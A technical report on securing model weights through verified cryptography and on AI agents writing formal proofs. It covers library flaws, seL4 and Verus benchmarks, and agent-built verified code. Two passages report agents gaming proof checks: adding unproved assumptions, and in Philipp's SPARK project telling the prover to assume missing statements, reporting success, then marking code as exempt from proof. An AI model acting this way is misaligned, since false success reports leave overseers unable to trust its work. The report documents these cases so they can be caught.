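A valid tag doesn't show that a chunk is in the right place. Suppose the file stores each nonce next to its chunk and uses no associated data. An attacker who can write to the storage could swap chunks 7 and 8, along with their nonces and tags. Every check would still pass, and the loader would build a model with some of its weights in the wrong places. If the associated data includes the chunk number, both tags fail after the swap. Including the total number of chunks also lets the loader detect a shortened file. The loader can't tell from the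 file alone that someone replaced all of it with an older, valid checkpoint, so it has to get the expected name from somewhere else.

Disk encryption gives weaker protection. AWS encrypts stored customer data in several services with AES-XTS, according to its paper *Formally verified AES-XTS*. The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an authentication tag, so altered data decrypts to nonsense without an error. AES-XTS protects against someone who steals the disk, but the weights still need their own tags to detect tampering.

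### What proofs about cryptographic code can cover

A functional-correctness proof for cryptographic code uses the published standard as its specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that such a proof rules out. A function in code for FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme, was supposed to return 255 if two lists of numbers were equal and 0 otherwise. It merged all the differences into one 16-bit number $d$ and shifted $d-1$ right by 8 bits instead of 16. If $d$ was 65,535, the function returned 255 even though the lists were different. The researchers couldn't prove the function correct, although it was only a few lines long, until they fixed the shift.

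Memory safety needs separate attention when the proof is about machine code. According to the soundness document for s2n-bignum, Amazon's collection of assembly routines for cryptography, the library's correctness theorems treat every memory address as readable. A routine could therefore read beyond its buffer, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed, and still satisfy the theorem. Amazon proves separately that routines stay within their buffers.

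Programmers also try to make the sequence of instructions and memory addresses independent of secrets, so that an observer learns nothing from timing or the cache. They call this constant-time code. For any two keys $k$ and $k'$ and the same public input $x$, it requires

$$\mathrm{trace}(k,x) = \mathrm{trace}(k',x),$$

where the trace lists every instruction executed and every address accessed. This is noninterference for an observer who sees the trace. Writing source code this way isn't enough, because, as Bernstein (2025), in *Fast, constant-time, correct*, warned, compilers can turn such code back into branches. The s2n-bignum proofs avoid the compiler by covering the machine code itself. They still can't guarantee that the processor takes the same time to execute an instruction on different data. Arm and Intel offer modes that promise this for listed instructions, but AMD doesn't.

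The protocol around the cipher needs its own proof, because even a correct implementation of AES-GCM will encrypt two chunks with the same nonce if the calling program supplies that nonce twice. A protocol proof covers an attacker who can record, alter and replay messages, and it usually assumes that the cipher is sound. Nobody has proved that AES is hard to break, so confidence in it rests on decades of failed attempts.

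### The main libraries

Ho and colleagues compared several verified libraries with unverified code on one older Intel processor. They built one of the libraries they tested, the Rust version of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The speeds in the table are theirs, except for the AWS-LC figure, which comes from AWS's *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. AWS-LC is Amazon's general cryptographic library. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are recent standards for key exchange and digital signatures that should resist quantum computers.

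| Library | Proof tools | What the proofs cover | Speed | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACL* and EverCrypt | F*, with Vale for assembly | Most modern algorithms, including AES-GCM | AES-GCM in the same range as OpenSSL; SHA-3 hashing over 40 percent slower than SymCrypt's Rust code | Firefox, Linux, Python |
| Fiat-Crypto | Rocq | Arithmetic for elliptic curves | Not in the comparison | Google's BoringSSL |
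| AWS-LC and s2n-bignum | HOL Light, CBMC, SAW | AES-256-GCM, elliptic curves, ML-KEM and others | ML-KEM 1.5–2.8 times as fast as earlier code | AWS services |
| libcrux | hax and F* | SHA-3, ML-KEM, parts of ML-DSA | SHA-3 about 6 percent slower than SymCrypt's C code; AES-GCM 6–12 times slower | Firefox, Signal, OpenSSH |
| SymCrypt (Rust) | Aeneas and Lean | SHA-3, ML-KEM, AES-GCM; several experimental algorithms | SHA-3 8 percent faster and ML-KEM 30–40 percent faster than its C code; AES-GCM about 11 percent slower | Windows, Azure Linux |

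The older projects generate code from a language suited to proofs. Bhargavan, who works on both HACL* and libcrux, reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that HACL* turns 245,000 lines of verified F* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* describes how Fiat-Crypto generates fast arithmetic from short mathematical descriptions, using steps proved correct once. The C compiler must still be trusted. Engineers often dislike maintaining generated code. Ho and colleagues note that companies adopting EverCrypt commonly kept their own unverified code for choosing the implementation that suits each processor.

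Newer projects verify code that engineers wrote themselves. AWS-LC uses a different tool for each layer. Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 191 memory- and type-safety proofs for ML-KEM's C code and 36 HOL Light proofs for its assembly. The link between layers is weaker because people, not a proof checker, compare what the assembly proofs guarantee with what the C proofs assume. No machine-checked proof connects the C function a program calls to the mathematical definition of ML-KEM.

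A tool called Aeneas translates SymCrypt's Rust code into Lean, which is feasible partly because Rust restricts how programs share memory. The proofs and models for 16,700 lines of Rust run to 237,000 lines, or about 14 per line of code, compared with 24 for seL4. People have to closely review only a small part of the proofs and models, including about 2,800 lines of core specification. The proofs don't cover side channels, which Microsoft's engineers test for in the compiled code.

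AI agents wrote most of SymCrypt's proofs, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. Verifying one layer of ML-KEM originally took the team about six months. An agent now takes about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify another algorithm.

Verified code can be fast. The fastest verified ML-KEM implementation in the comparison came from Formosa, a project whose programmers control individual processor instructions. It encrypted and decrypted two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's C code. For loading weights, the speed of AES-GCM matters more than that of ML-KEM. If a fast library took 5 minutes to decrypt a terabyte with AES-GCM, libcrux might take 30 to 60 minutes, although splitting the chunks across several processor cores could reduce that time.

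### Flaws in libraries advertised as verified

Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, once advertised the library as "safe to use and free of bugs", as Bernstein's slides record. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and so has a commercial interest in the dispute, but anyone can check the calculations it published.

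| Flaw | Location | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong byte order on some platforms | Unverified code | Decryption failures in Signal |
| 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs | Unverified code | Nonces repeat when it returns to zero |
| Missing check on the other party's public key | Unverified code | An attacker can force a predictable session key |
| Two departures from the ML-DSA standard | Unverified code | The signature checker doesn't fully follow the standard |
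| Wrong rounding constant and a missing step | ML-KEM specification | The proof has the wrong target |
| 12-bit numbers described as fitting in one bit | ML-KEM proof | The proof relies on a false statement |
| Wrong rule for multiplication | ML-DSA specification | Proofs for one type of processor are unsound |

The counter flaw in hpke-rs is relevant to unlocking weights because a key server could use HPKE, which the library implements, to send a data key to the loader. HPKE is a standard way to encrypt data for the holder of a public key. One short message wouldn't exhaust the counter, but the 15-day stream of training checkpoints would. Rust's memory safety doesn't stop the counter from wrapping round, because release builds allow this without an error by default.

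The wrong rounding constant shows how a specification error can survive. ML-KEM compresses numbers to $d$ bits and later expands a compressed number $x$ by calculating

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor.$$

The specification used 1,664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. With $d=1$, zero should expand to zero, but the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", found that the running code used the right constant. An attempt to prove that the code met the specification would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made F* accept the module containing that proof without checking it, although Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

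Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to the first reports earlier the same day. He wrote that no bugs had been found in the verified code, that libcrux was still a pre-release, and that the guarantees applied only to its verified modules. He accepted blame for an error in fallback code for certain processors. He also wrote that every change had to pass verification again before Cryspen merged it. Symbolic Software says the automated checks skip the slow proofs by default, and that it found no setting in the repository that turns them on. Both statements could be true if Cryspen ran F* on every change but exempted the modules with slow proofs, though passing would then be little evidence that those modules were correct.

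Symbolic Software says Cryspen also blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted the same fixes four days later. Cryspen has since revised its documentation, and its *Security Policy* promises a security advisory for any release that fixes bugs, starting in February 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

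Other verified libraries have had similar trouble, on a smaller scale. Bhargavan reports that the HACL* team twice found errors in its specifications over nine years, and that users more often found bugs in the unverified, platform-specific C code. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's library, but AWS and Cryspen differed in how well they documented the limits and whether they ran the proofs automatically. While verifying SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues found that its SHA-3 code could return a few wrong bytes when a program read a long output in several pieces. Microsoft's engineers had independently found the same bug by testing.

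A developer choosing a library should therefore run all the proofs itself, without exempting any modules, and have someone compare the specification with the published standard.

### Beyond the ciphers

Even with these flaws, the ciphers are better verified than anything else that handles the weights. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* reports proofs that AWS's optimised AES-256-GCM is memory-safe and matches its specification. The proofs used SAW, which handles inputs of bounded size, so a developer should check that they cover 1 MB chunks. AWS has also proved that its AES-XTS decryption for Arm processors is correct for inputs from 16 bytes to 16 MB, but it hasn't finished proving that the code runs in constant time.

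None of these proofs covers the code that numbers the chunks, builds the associated data and rejects a mismatch, because each developer writes that code for its own file format. This gap would probably be the cheapest to close. The program might have a few hundred lines, and its specification is short: it outputs data only if that data is chunk $i$ of the named checkpoint, and it never encrypts two chunks with the same key and nonce. At a few dollars per line, using AI to verify the program would cost very little compared with the time people would need to review the theorem.

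A proof about AES also assumes that the key is unpredictable. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a change to Debian Linux's version of OpenSSL made keys guessable, even though the ciphers still worked correctly. The proof may also not cover erasing the key. Ho and colleagues assume that SymCrypt's erasing function works, because their tools can't analyse it.

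Certificates, the signed files that identify the other end of a connection, have a complicated format that programs often misread. Researchers have built verified certificate parsers, but Bhargavan, in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, considers verifying all of OpenSSL too much work, because each component takes many student-years. According to *GCD* (2026), the verified libraries HACL* and libcrux lack a sufficiently general version of a calculation needed to generate keys for RSA, an older public-key method still used to wrap keys.

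Proofs are rarest for the systems that hold the master key. HSM firmware is usually closed-source, and a cloud key-management service is a large distributed program with administrators, backups and logs. Researchers have proved properties of the protocol behind AWS's key-management service, but those proofs don't cover the running service or the access rules its customers write. A rule that lets any server in the training cluster unwrap the data key would give an intruder on any of them the whole model, even if the cryptography worked correctly.

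### Copies recorded today

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange, so a spy could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when such a machine exists. AES-256 isn't vulnerable in the same way, since the best known quantum attack would still take about $2^{128}$ steps. A stolen checkpoint is safe from this threat if the developer wrapped its data key with an AES master key and nobody recorded the data key in transit. If the developer wrapped the data key with RSA, or sent it to the loader over a connection set up with elliptic curves, a spy with a quantum computer would need only the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped key or a recording of the key transfer.

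ML-KEM replaces the vulnerable step. The US standards institute published it in 2024, and Amazon presents its verified version as protection against this kind of attack. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle, as the comparison of libraries shows. But the code is new, and several of the flaws found in libcrux involved it. Developers can reduce that risk by combining ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so a spy has to break both.

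Switching key exchange to ML-KEM is urgent because it protects only keys sent after the switch. A developer can re-encrypt its own old checkpoints with new keys, but it can't change a copy that someone else has already recorded. By the time a quantum computer can decrypt that copy, the model may have lost most of its commercial value, but it could still be dangerous if it can help people make weapons. Replacing signatures is less urgent for secrecy, because forging one in the future won't decrypt an old recording.

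## Language models proving existing theorems about systems code

AI agents wrote most of SymCrypt's proofs and the whole xv6 proof, but people guided them throughout, so those projects don't show how much a model can do alone. Several research groups have measured this more directly by removing the proofs from a system that experts had already verified and asking a model to write new ones, which a proof assistant then checks.

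### How a model and a proof checker work together

At each point in a proof, the proof assistant displays a proof state, which lists the goals (statements still to prove) and the available facts. The model proposes a step, usually a tactic (a command that simplifies or splits a goal) with the names of some lemmas to use. The proof assistant runs the step and returns either an error or a new proof state. This continues until no goals remain or the budget runs out.

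*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from a C program. Given that every array element before position $i$ fits in 32 bits, and that element $i$ does too, the model had to prove the same for element $j$, where $j \le i$. It first applied the fact about earlier elements, but this left the goal $j < i$ unproved in the proof assistant Rocq. The model then split the proof into two cases, using its original step for $j < i$ and the fact about element $i$ for $j = i$. On 280 tasks from C programs and the Linux kernel, this agent proved up to 60 percent, at about half the cost of the best earlier system, which proved 47 percent.

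A program can also make the model try many steps and search among the results. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built a system that generates 128 candidate steps for a proof state and runs them in Isabelle/HOL. It scores each new state by how probable the model considered the steps that led there:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t),$$

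where $a_t$ is the step taken in state $s_t$ and $L$ is the length of the path. Dividing by $L$ keeps long proofs from scoring badly just because they are long. The system then continues from the highest-scoring states.

Many candidate proof steps contain small mistakes, which the system tries to repair using fixed rules. It replaces nonexistent lemmas with real ones that have similar names, and if a tactic doesn't fit the goal, the system tries other common tactics with the same lemmas. Other tools discard duplicate states and goals that have a counterexample. For one theorem about overflow in signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps, and this filtering left about 2,250. If the search still fails, the system passes the best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends goals to conventional automated provers.

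### A short goal from seL4

One seL4 theorem concerns an operation that swaps two capabilities. If the kernel's data contains no dangling pointers (references to objects that don't exist), it should contain none afterwards:

$$\{\text{no dangling pointers, both capabilities valid}\}\ \ \text{swap}\ \ \{\text{no dangling pointers}\}$$

The first braces describe the state before the swap, and the second the state after it.

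The human proof is three lines long. The first uses a standard tactic, `simp`, to replace the name of the operation with its definition, which is a sequence of smaller operations. The second alternates `simp` with a specialised tactic, `wp`, until no goals remain. The third ends the proof. `wp` works backwards through the smaller operations, as AWS's software does for the Nitro Isolation Engine. It relies on lemmas that the seL4 team has already proved about each operation, and the expert's main contribution is knowing which ones to supply.

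He and colleagues gave this theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with web search turned off. Both models recognised that it came from seL4 but misused `wp`. One attempt cited a lemma that isn't in the library, and another ended with seven goals unproved. Several rounds of error messages didn't help. A general model has probably seen far fewer examples of `wp` than of ordinary Isabelle tactics, and the name `wp` gives little indication of how the tactic behaves. He and colleagues left for future work whether a frontier model would do better as an agent that runs tools and inspects proof states.

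### Results on the seL4 proofs

He and colleagues instead trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 181,887 pairs of proof states and next steps from seL4. They tested it on theorems that the FVEL benchmark excludes from its training set. The full system proved up to 77.6 percent of them, compared with 40.3 percent for Sledgehammer alone and 7.8 and 5.6 percent for two earlier language-model methods, FVEL and Selene. The paper's counts of solved and unsolved theorems give 75.8 percent, so "about three-quarters" is a safer summary.

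Most of the improvement came from training on seL4. Mistral proved none of the theorems with the same search but no such training, and 59.8 percent with the training but without Sledgehammer. He and colleagues also tested the general model DeepSeek v3.2 on 200 of the theorems. It proved 5.5 percent unaided and 52 percent with search, retrieved examples and Sledgehammer, while the trained system proved 70 percent of the same sample.

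*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoReal, a system that writes a whole proof at once and checks it with Isabelle only at the end. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of what it does. The model proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67 percent). It did worse on two files that matter for protecting weights, proving 43 percent of the theorems in one from the confidentiality proof and 28 percent in one from the proof that connects the specification to the C code.

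*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used general models without extra training. Its system looks for earlier proofs that passed through a similar proof state and shows the model how those proofs continued. Ahn and colleagues tested it on 223 seL4 theorems at three levels of difficulty. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it proved 77 of the 100 easiest, 36 of the next 100 and 7 of the 23 hardest. With GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, it proved only 69 and 33 at the first two levels. Ahn and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions lowered GPT-4.1's performance.

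### Results on verified Rust systems

Language models score highest on proofs in Verus, the tool that Amazon used for parts of its isolation engine. A Verus proof consists of annotations in Rust code, and an automatic solver fills in many of the small steps between them. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 tasks from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task comes with an average of 498 lines of specification.

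The study compared two agent designs. A general coding agent got a short prompt and could read files, run Verus and revise its proof freely. A specialised agent followed a planned sequence of small repairs, with a limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes.

| Model | General coding agent | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
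| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | Not run |

The specialised agent helped weaker models, which often made syntax errors, but stronger models completed fewer proof tasks with it than with the general agent, probably because it forced them to work in small steps. For one function, Sonnet 4.5 needed ten of these steps and ran out of time. With the general agent, it wrote a 53-line change and got it right in three tries over two and a half minutes.

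Even strong models depended heavily on the checker, Verus. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with a single run of Verus on only 3 percent of tasks. The models also needed a second program to stop them from cheating, for example by adding an unproved assumption. Without this program, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14 percent of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7 percent. With it, every model's rate fell below 1.5 percent, and the remaining cheats didn't count as successes. A developer who uses models to write proofs would need a similar check, because Verus accepts whatever assumptions a proof declares.

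The original version of *VeruSAGE*, by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, reported a best result of just over 80 percent in December 2025. The revised version added Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from 2026. Newer frontier models may well score higher.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

The older Selene method's scores depend heavily on the test. In the original study, the method proved 27 percent of 340 seL4 theorems with GPT-4. When He and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on the FVEL theorems, it proved 5.6 percent. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4.1, and it proved 54 percent of the theorems at their easiest level and 23 percent at the next. The models also differed, but that can't explain why GPT-4o scored so much lower than the older GPT-4.

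| Study | Theorems | Help supplied | Effort allowed for each theorem | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 from seL4, mostly a random sample | Training on other seL4 proofs | Long search; 58% of successes took under 10 minutes | 77.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | All 660 in ten chosen seL4 files | Training, plus the lemmas and definitions that the human proof used | 256 attempts | 51.67% |
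| Ahn and colleagues | 223 chosen from seL4 | Similar proofs and relevant lemma names | About 30 model queries on average | 85% on the easiest level, with GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Yang and colleagues | 849 from Rust systems, without trivial functions | Statements of the human proof's lemmas | Agent decides when to stop | 94% |
| Afonso and colleagues | 280 from C programs, including 200 of the largest in their set | Rocq search commands and source files | Limited budget | 60% |

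The help a model is given can matter more than which model is used. In a test by Zhang and colleagues on 105 of their theorems, AutoReal proved 57 when given the lemmas and definitions from the human proof, but only 24 without them. Someone proving a new theorem doesn't have that list, and finding the right lemmas is a large part of the work. AutoReal's overall score also depends on the number of attempts, falling from 51.67 percent with 256 attempts per theorem to 37.12 percent with 5.

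Some tests also include goals that are impossible to prove. He et al. found real counterexamples in 23 of the 241 failures they checked, probably because the benchmark's creators left out an assumption when extracting each theorem. Afonso et al. don't know how many of their 200 large C tasks are provable. The 60 percent result may therefore be better than it looks.

### Whether the models had already seen the proofs

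The seL4 proofs have been public for years, so they may have been in a model's original training data. When He and colleagues compared their system's proofs with the human ones, they found little similarity, especially for long proofs. Zhang and colleagues report that 93.55 percent of AutoReal's successful proofs differ from the originals. These differences make word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model could still have memorized the idea of a proof and written it differently. Mistral proved nothing before its seL4 training, which is stronger evidence that its later proofs weren't memorized during its original training.

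Near-duplicate theorems are a subtler problem. Large proof projects often contain them, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Ahn and colleagues removed each target theorem from their system's library, but their leading example shows why this isn't enough. For a target theorem about the kernel's main entry point, the system retrieved one that differed only in its name and one technical detail and had exactly the same proof. Reusing that proof is sensible when maintaining seL4, but it is little evidence that the system can prove something new.

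Two results suggest that the models can also handle unfamiliar material. A system by He and colleagues proved 69.8 percent of theorems from parts of seL4 that were entirely absent from the training set. Yang and colleagues obtained the code of the Atmosphere operating system before its public release, and Opus 4.5 completed 93 percent of the Atmosphere tasks, almost the same as its overall score. Atmosphere is now public, so researchers will need other unpublished code to test newer models.

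### From most of the lemmas to a whole kernel

A model that proves 77.6 percent of lemmas hasn't done 77.6 percent of the work. Suppose a project has 1,000 lemmas. The model proves 776 of them, whose human proofs average 3 lines, and fails on 224 that average 18 lines. Its share of the proof is

$$\frac{776 \times 3}{776 \times 3 + 224 \times 18} = \frac{2{,}328}{6{,}360} \approx 37\%.$$

These numbers are close to the real ones. The human proofs of the theorems that He and colleagues' system proved total 6,235 lines, an average of just under three lines each. That is 36.2 percent of the human proof lines for all the theorems they tested. The system proved only about 20 percent of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. If human effort grows in proportion to proof length, experts would still have to do nearly two-thirds of the work.

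He and colleagues also estimate that their system saves experts 79.8 percent of the effort of writing proofs, though their earlier preprint gave 71.1 percent. To make the estimate, they gave the system the first part of a human proof and checked whether it could finish. But the estimate counts every theorem equally, whether its proof has one line or fifty, and nearly all of the 79.8 percent comes from theorems that the system could already prove without help.

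The tests also leave out the work of deciding which lemmas to prove. In 460 of the Verus tasks, the human proof used helper lemmas, and Yang and colleagues normally gave the model the statements of those lemmas. Without these statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell only from 92 to 87 percent, but the average cost was $52 a task, compared with $13.65 for the full set of normal tasks. On the hardest project, a verified controller for the cluster tool Kubernetes, Opus 4.5 proved only 41 percent, at $96 a task.

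Many of those failures involved invariants, which are statements that hold in every state a system can reach. As in the proof of the copy function's loop, every step must preserve the statement. The property the engineer cares about is often too weak for this. Suppose an egress gate may send at most $M$ bytes in total. It keeps a counter $c$ and sends a message of $n$ bytes only if $c + n \le M$. If $s$ is the number of bytes it has really sent, the goal is to prove

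$$s \le M.$$

This statement alone doesn't rule out a state where $s = M$ but $c = 0$, from which the gate would send too much. The gate never reaches that state, but the proof has to establish this. The engineer therefore proves a stronger statement,

$$s = c \quad\text{and}\quad c \le M,$$

which every step does preserve. Here the extra condition is easy to find. In a kernel, it may involve every thread, page table and capability at once. Yang and colleagues found that even the best models struggled to invent such conditions.

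A kernel proof must also be complete. Opus 4.5 left 52 of the 849 Verus tasks unproved, and a single false lemma among those 52 could hide a bug that leaks the weights. People can finish the remaining proofs, but these are likely to be the hardest. The size of a real project adds to the difficulty. Yang and colleagues put everything relevant to a task in one file. Sonnet 4.5 solved two tasks in this form, but when given the same tasks inside the full Atmosphere project, it finished one and used up its quota on the other after an hour and more than $40.

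The test on unfinished proofs is closer to ordinary verification work. Atmosphere had a file with ten unproved lemmas, and Sonnet 4.5 completed the file in 12 minutes for $11. It also flagged five lemmas in the file as needing different statements, and the human experts agreed. One of these lemmas was that the rest of a list never contains its first item, which is false for the list 1, 1.

Sonnet 4.5 then completed 23 of 25 unfinished proofs elsewhere in Atmosphere. The experts had already written much of the argument for 17 of the 25. The model finished 16 of these when it could see that work, but only 6 when it started from scratch.

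## AI agents building verified software from the start

The models that proved theorems about seL4 and Atmosphere worked from definitions and theorem statements that experts had already written. A new egress gate or weight loader has neither, so someone has to choose its data structures, write its specification, decide which lemmas to prove, and revise all of this when a proof turns out to be impossible. Since late 2025, AI agents have done much of this work.

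### Working on a whole project

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains why coding agents suit proof work. When its author got frustrated in Lean, the cause was usually an earlier choice of definitions rather than a single proof, and fixing it meant rewriting several definitions and the proofs that used them. Coding agents already do this kind of work on ordinary software, by searching a project, editing many files and rerunning the build until it succeeds. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the team behind the verification language F*, dates the improvement in agents' proof work to the arrival of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and similar models inside coding agents.

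*Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) documents a project in which people defined a small programming language in Lean and agents proved that its programs use only the resources their types declare. The finished work has over 14,000 lines. For one theorem, the agent's only instruction was to prove it. The agent searched the project for useful lemmas, wrote a proof outline with gaps and edited it 23 times. Lean found errors in the first 17 checks and accepted the 240-line proof on the 18th.

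The agents completed 164 of the project's 189 tasks (87 percent). People had to help with 16 percent of all tasks, but with 35 percent of those that required the agent to turn an informal description into a theorem before proving it. Agents sometimes overlooked lemmas the project already contained, and they often got lost in long proofs unless someone divided the work into stages. They were no use for discussing the design, because they agreed with whatever the person suggested.

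In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq in about 96 hours, proving that one stage of a compiler translates programs correctly. She wrote none of the proof code herself, but she chose which goal to tackle next and explained the reasoning in ordinary language when the agent got stuck. A comparable proof had taken her several months, but Claude started from that proof and adapted its technique.

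The F* team has reported larger projects. Its agents wrote a garbage collector (code that reclaims unused memory) for the OCaml language, with more than 100,000 lines of proof. According to F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server*, agents also built a first verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, in about two weeks for around $3,000 in tokens. A key server could use TLS to send a data key to a weight loader.

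The TLS project has over 130,000 lines, far more than anyone could review in two weeks, so the team arranged the work to avoid most of that review. People check a short, general definition of what it means for a program to follow a protocol, and F* checks that the TLS code satisfies it. That leaves a few thousand lines that specify the protocol itself, which agents also wrote, using the published standard as a reference.

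Tokens are now cheap compared with expert time. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports that an agent turned two written proofs, one by people and one by an AI, into Isabelle. Each came to about 2,000 lines and cost about $140, not including human review. The AI's version needed more rounds of review.

These accounts come from people who already knew proof assistants well, and successes are more likely to be published. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues call their account of the F* work anecdotal. An engineer at AdaCore, which sells tools for the SPARK language, described an agent that wrote good Ada code but, when asked to prove that the code had no run-time errors, proved almost nothing and filled the code with annotations excusing the failed checks.

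### Philipp's collection of security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports much better results with SPARK. At the German security company secunet, supervised agents running first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 wrote cryptographic code, a TLS 1.3 messaging client, a certificate authority, and software for SSH and private networks. The code has 77,700 lines and 49,280 proof obligations, which are small statements to prove, such as that an index stays within its array. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, accepted them all. A person wrote one module, a lookup table that accounts for 1,800 of the lines and about a tenth of the obligations.

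For each program, the agent wrote tests, a specification and code, then ran the prover. When a check failed, it decided whether the cause was a bug, a missing condition, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the prover, and first tried the repair that took the least work. The agent followed an instruction file on writing code that is easy to prove and, after each project, added what it had learned. That file may be why Philipp's agents succeeded and AdaCore's failed. The human supervisor chose among designs and reviewed specifications.

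Two cryptographic schemes, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Philipp's claim that supervision takes 20 to 40 times less time than verification by hand is based only on FrodoKEM. The supervisor spent about six hours on it, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program. The ratio is 40, or about 20 if the supervisor's time includes review and work on the instruction file. Philipp describes the comparison as illustrative only.

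The ratio also applies to a fairly weak guarantee. The FrodoKEM proof shows that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses an uninitialised value, but not that it correctly implements FrodoKEM. Among the cryptographic code, only the hash functions, AES and the X25519 key exchange have proofs of functional correctness. It would be wrong to divide seL4's 11 person-years by 20 or 40, because seL4's team proved much more.

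"Verified" also means different things in the two TLS projects. The F* code provably follows a specification of the protocol, while Philipp's code provably avoids run-time errors. Neither project proved that an eavesdropper can't learn the session key, the guarantee a developer sending a data key would most want.

### Bugs that passed every proof

FrodoKEM packs a message into a list of numbers, and the number of bits in each depends on the security level. The agent's code always packed two bits, which is right only for the lowest level. GNATprove accepted the code because it caused no run-time errors. The code also passed the official tests for the lowest level, and only the tests for the higher levels exposed the mistake.

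The other bug was in SSH, where the two computers derive their encryption keys by hashing several values joined together. The standard requires the first of these formulas, but the agent wrote the second:

$$\mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, H \,\|\, X \,\|\, id) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{HASH}(K \,\|\, X \,\|\, H \,\|\, id)$$

Here $K$ is a shared secret, $H$ is a hash of the opening exchange, $X$ is a letter indicating which key to derive, and $id$ identifies the session. The program never crashed, so it passed every proof. The opening exchange also worked, because it depends on $H$ and not on the derived keys. The program failed only when reading the first encrypted packet from OpenSSH, a widely used, independently written implementation.

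If the agent had written both ends of the connection, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed. The F* team's proofs might also have missed this kind of mistake. The team proved that a client and server that have seen the same messages derive the same keys, which would still be true if the specification swapped two fields on both sides. But the team also tested its code by connecting it to OpenSSL, and that test would have failed.

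Such tests catch bugs that make two programs disagree. They miss a loader that fails to erase its key, or copies it somewhere it shouldn't, because that loader still works with every other program. They also miss timing leaks, so Philipp added two tools that look for timing differences in cryptographic code and required the agent's code to pass them. Passing is evidence that the code has no timing leaks, but it isn't proof.

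Philipp's agent also cheated. When it couldn't prove parts of its first ML-KEM program, it told the prover to assume the missing statements and reported success. A person noticed, and the instruction file now forbids this. The agent then began marking code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban exemptions because networking code needs them, so people still have to review each one.

### What people still have to check

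A proof checker can confirm that a theorem has been proved, but not that it was worth proving. That leaves reviewers with four questions, shown here for a weight loader.

| Question | How the loader's proof could mislead | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the specification say what the developer meant? | It requires the right weights in memory but doesn't forbid copying the key elsewhere | Compare it with the security goal, and test against independent software |
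| Is the theorem empty? | No real file meets its conditions | Prove that an ordinary checkpoint meets them |
| What did the prover accept without proof? | The agent assumed that the tag comparison always works | List every axiom, assumption and piece of exempt code |
| Does the formal model match the machine? | The model has no network card that can read memory directly | Run the model and the real hardware on the same tests |

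An empty theorem is easy to write by accident. Suppose the loader's file format numbers its chunks from 0, and an agent has to prove that the loader releases only authenticated chunks. The agent limits the theorem to "well-formed" files, using a definition from another module that numbers chunks from 1. With $\mathrm{first}(F)$ as the number of the first chunk in file $F$, the theorem becomes:

$$\text{for every } F,\ \text{ if } \mathrm{first}(F)=0 \text{ and } \mathrm{first}(F)\ge 1,\ \text{ then } \mathrm{load}(F) \text{ releases only authenticated chunks.}$$

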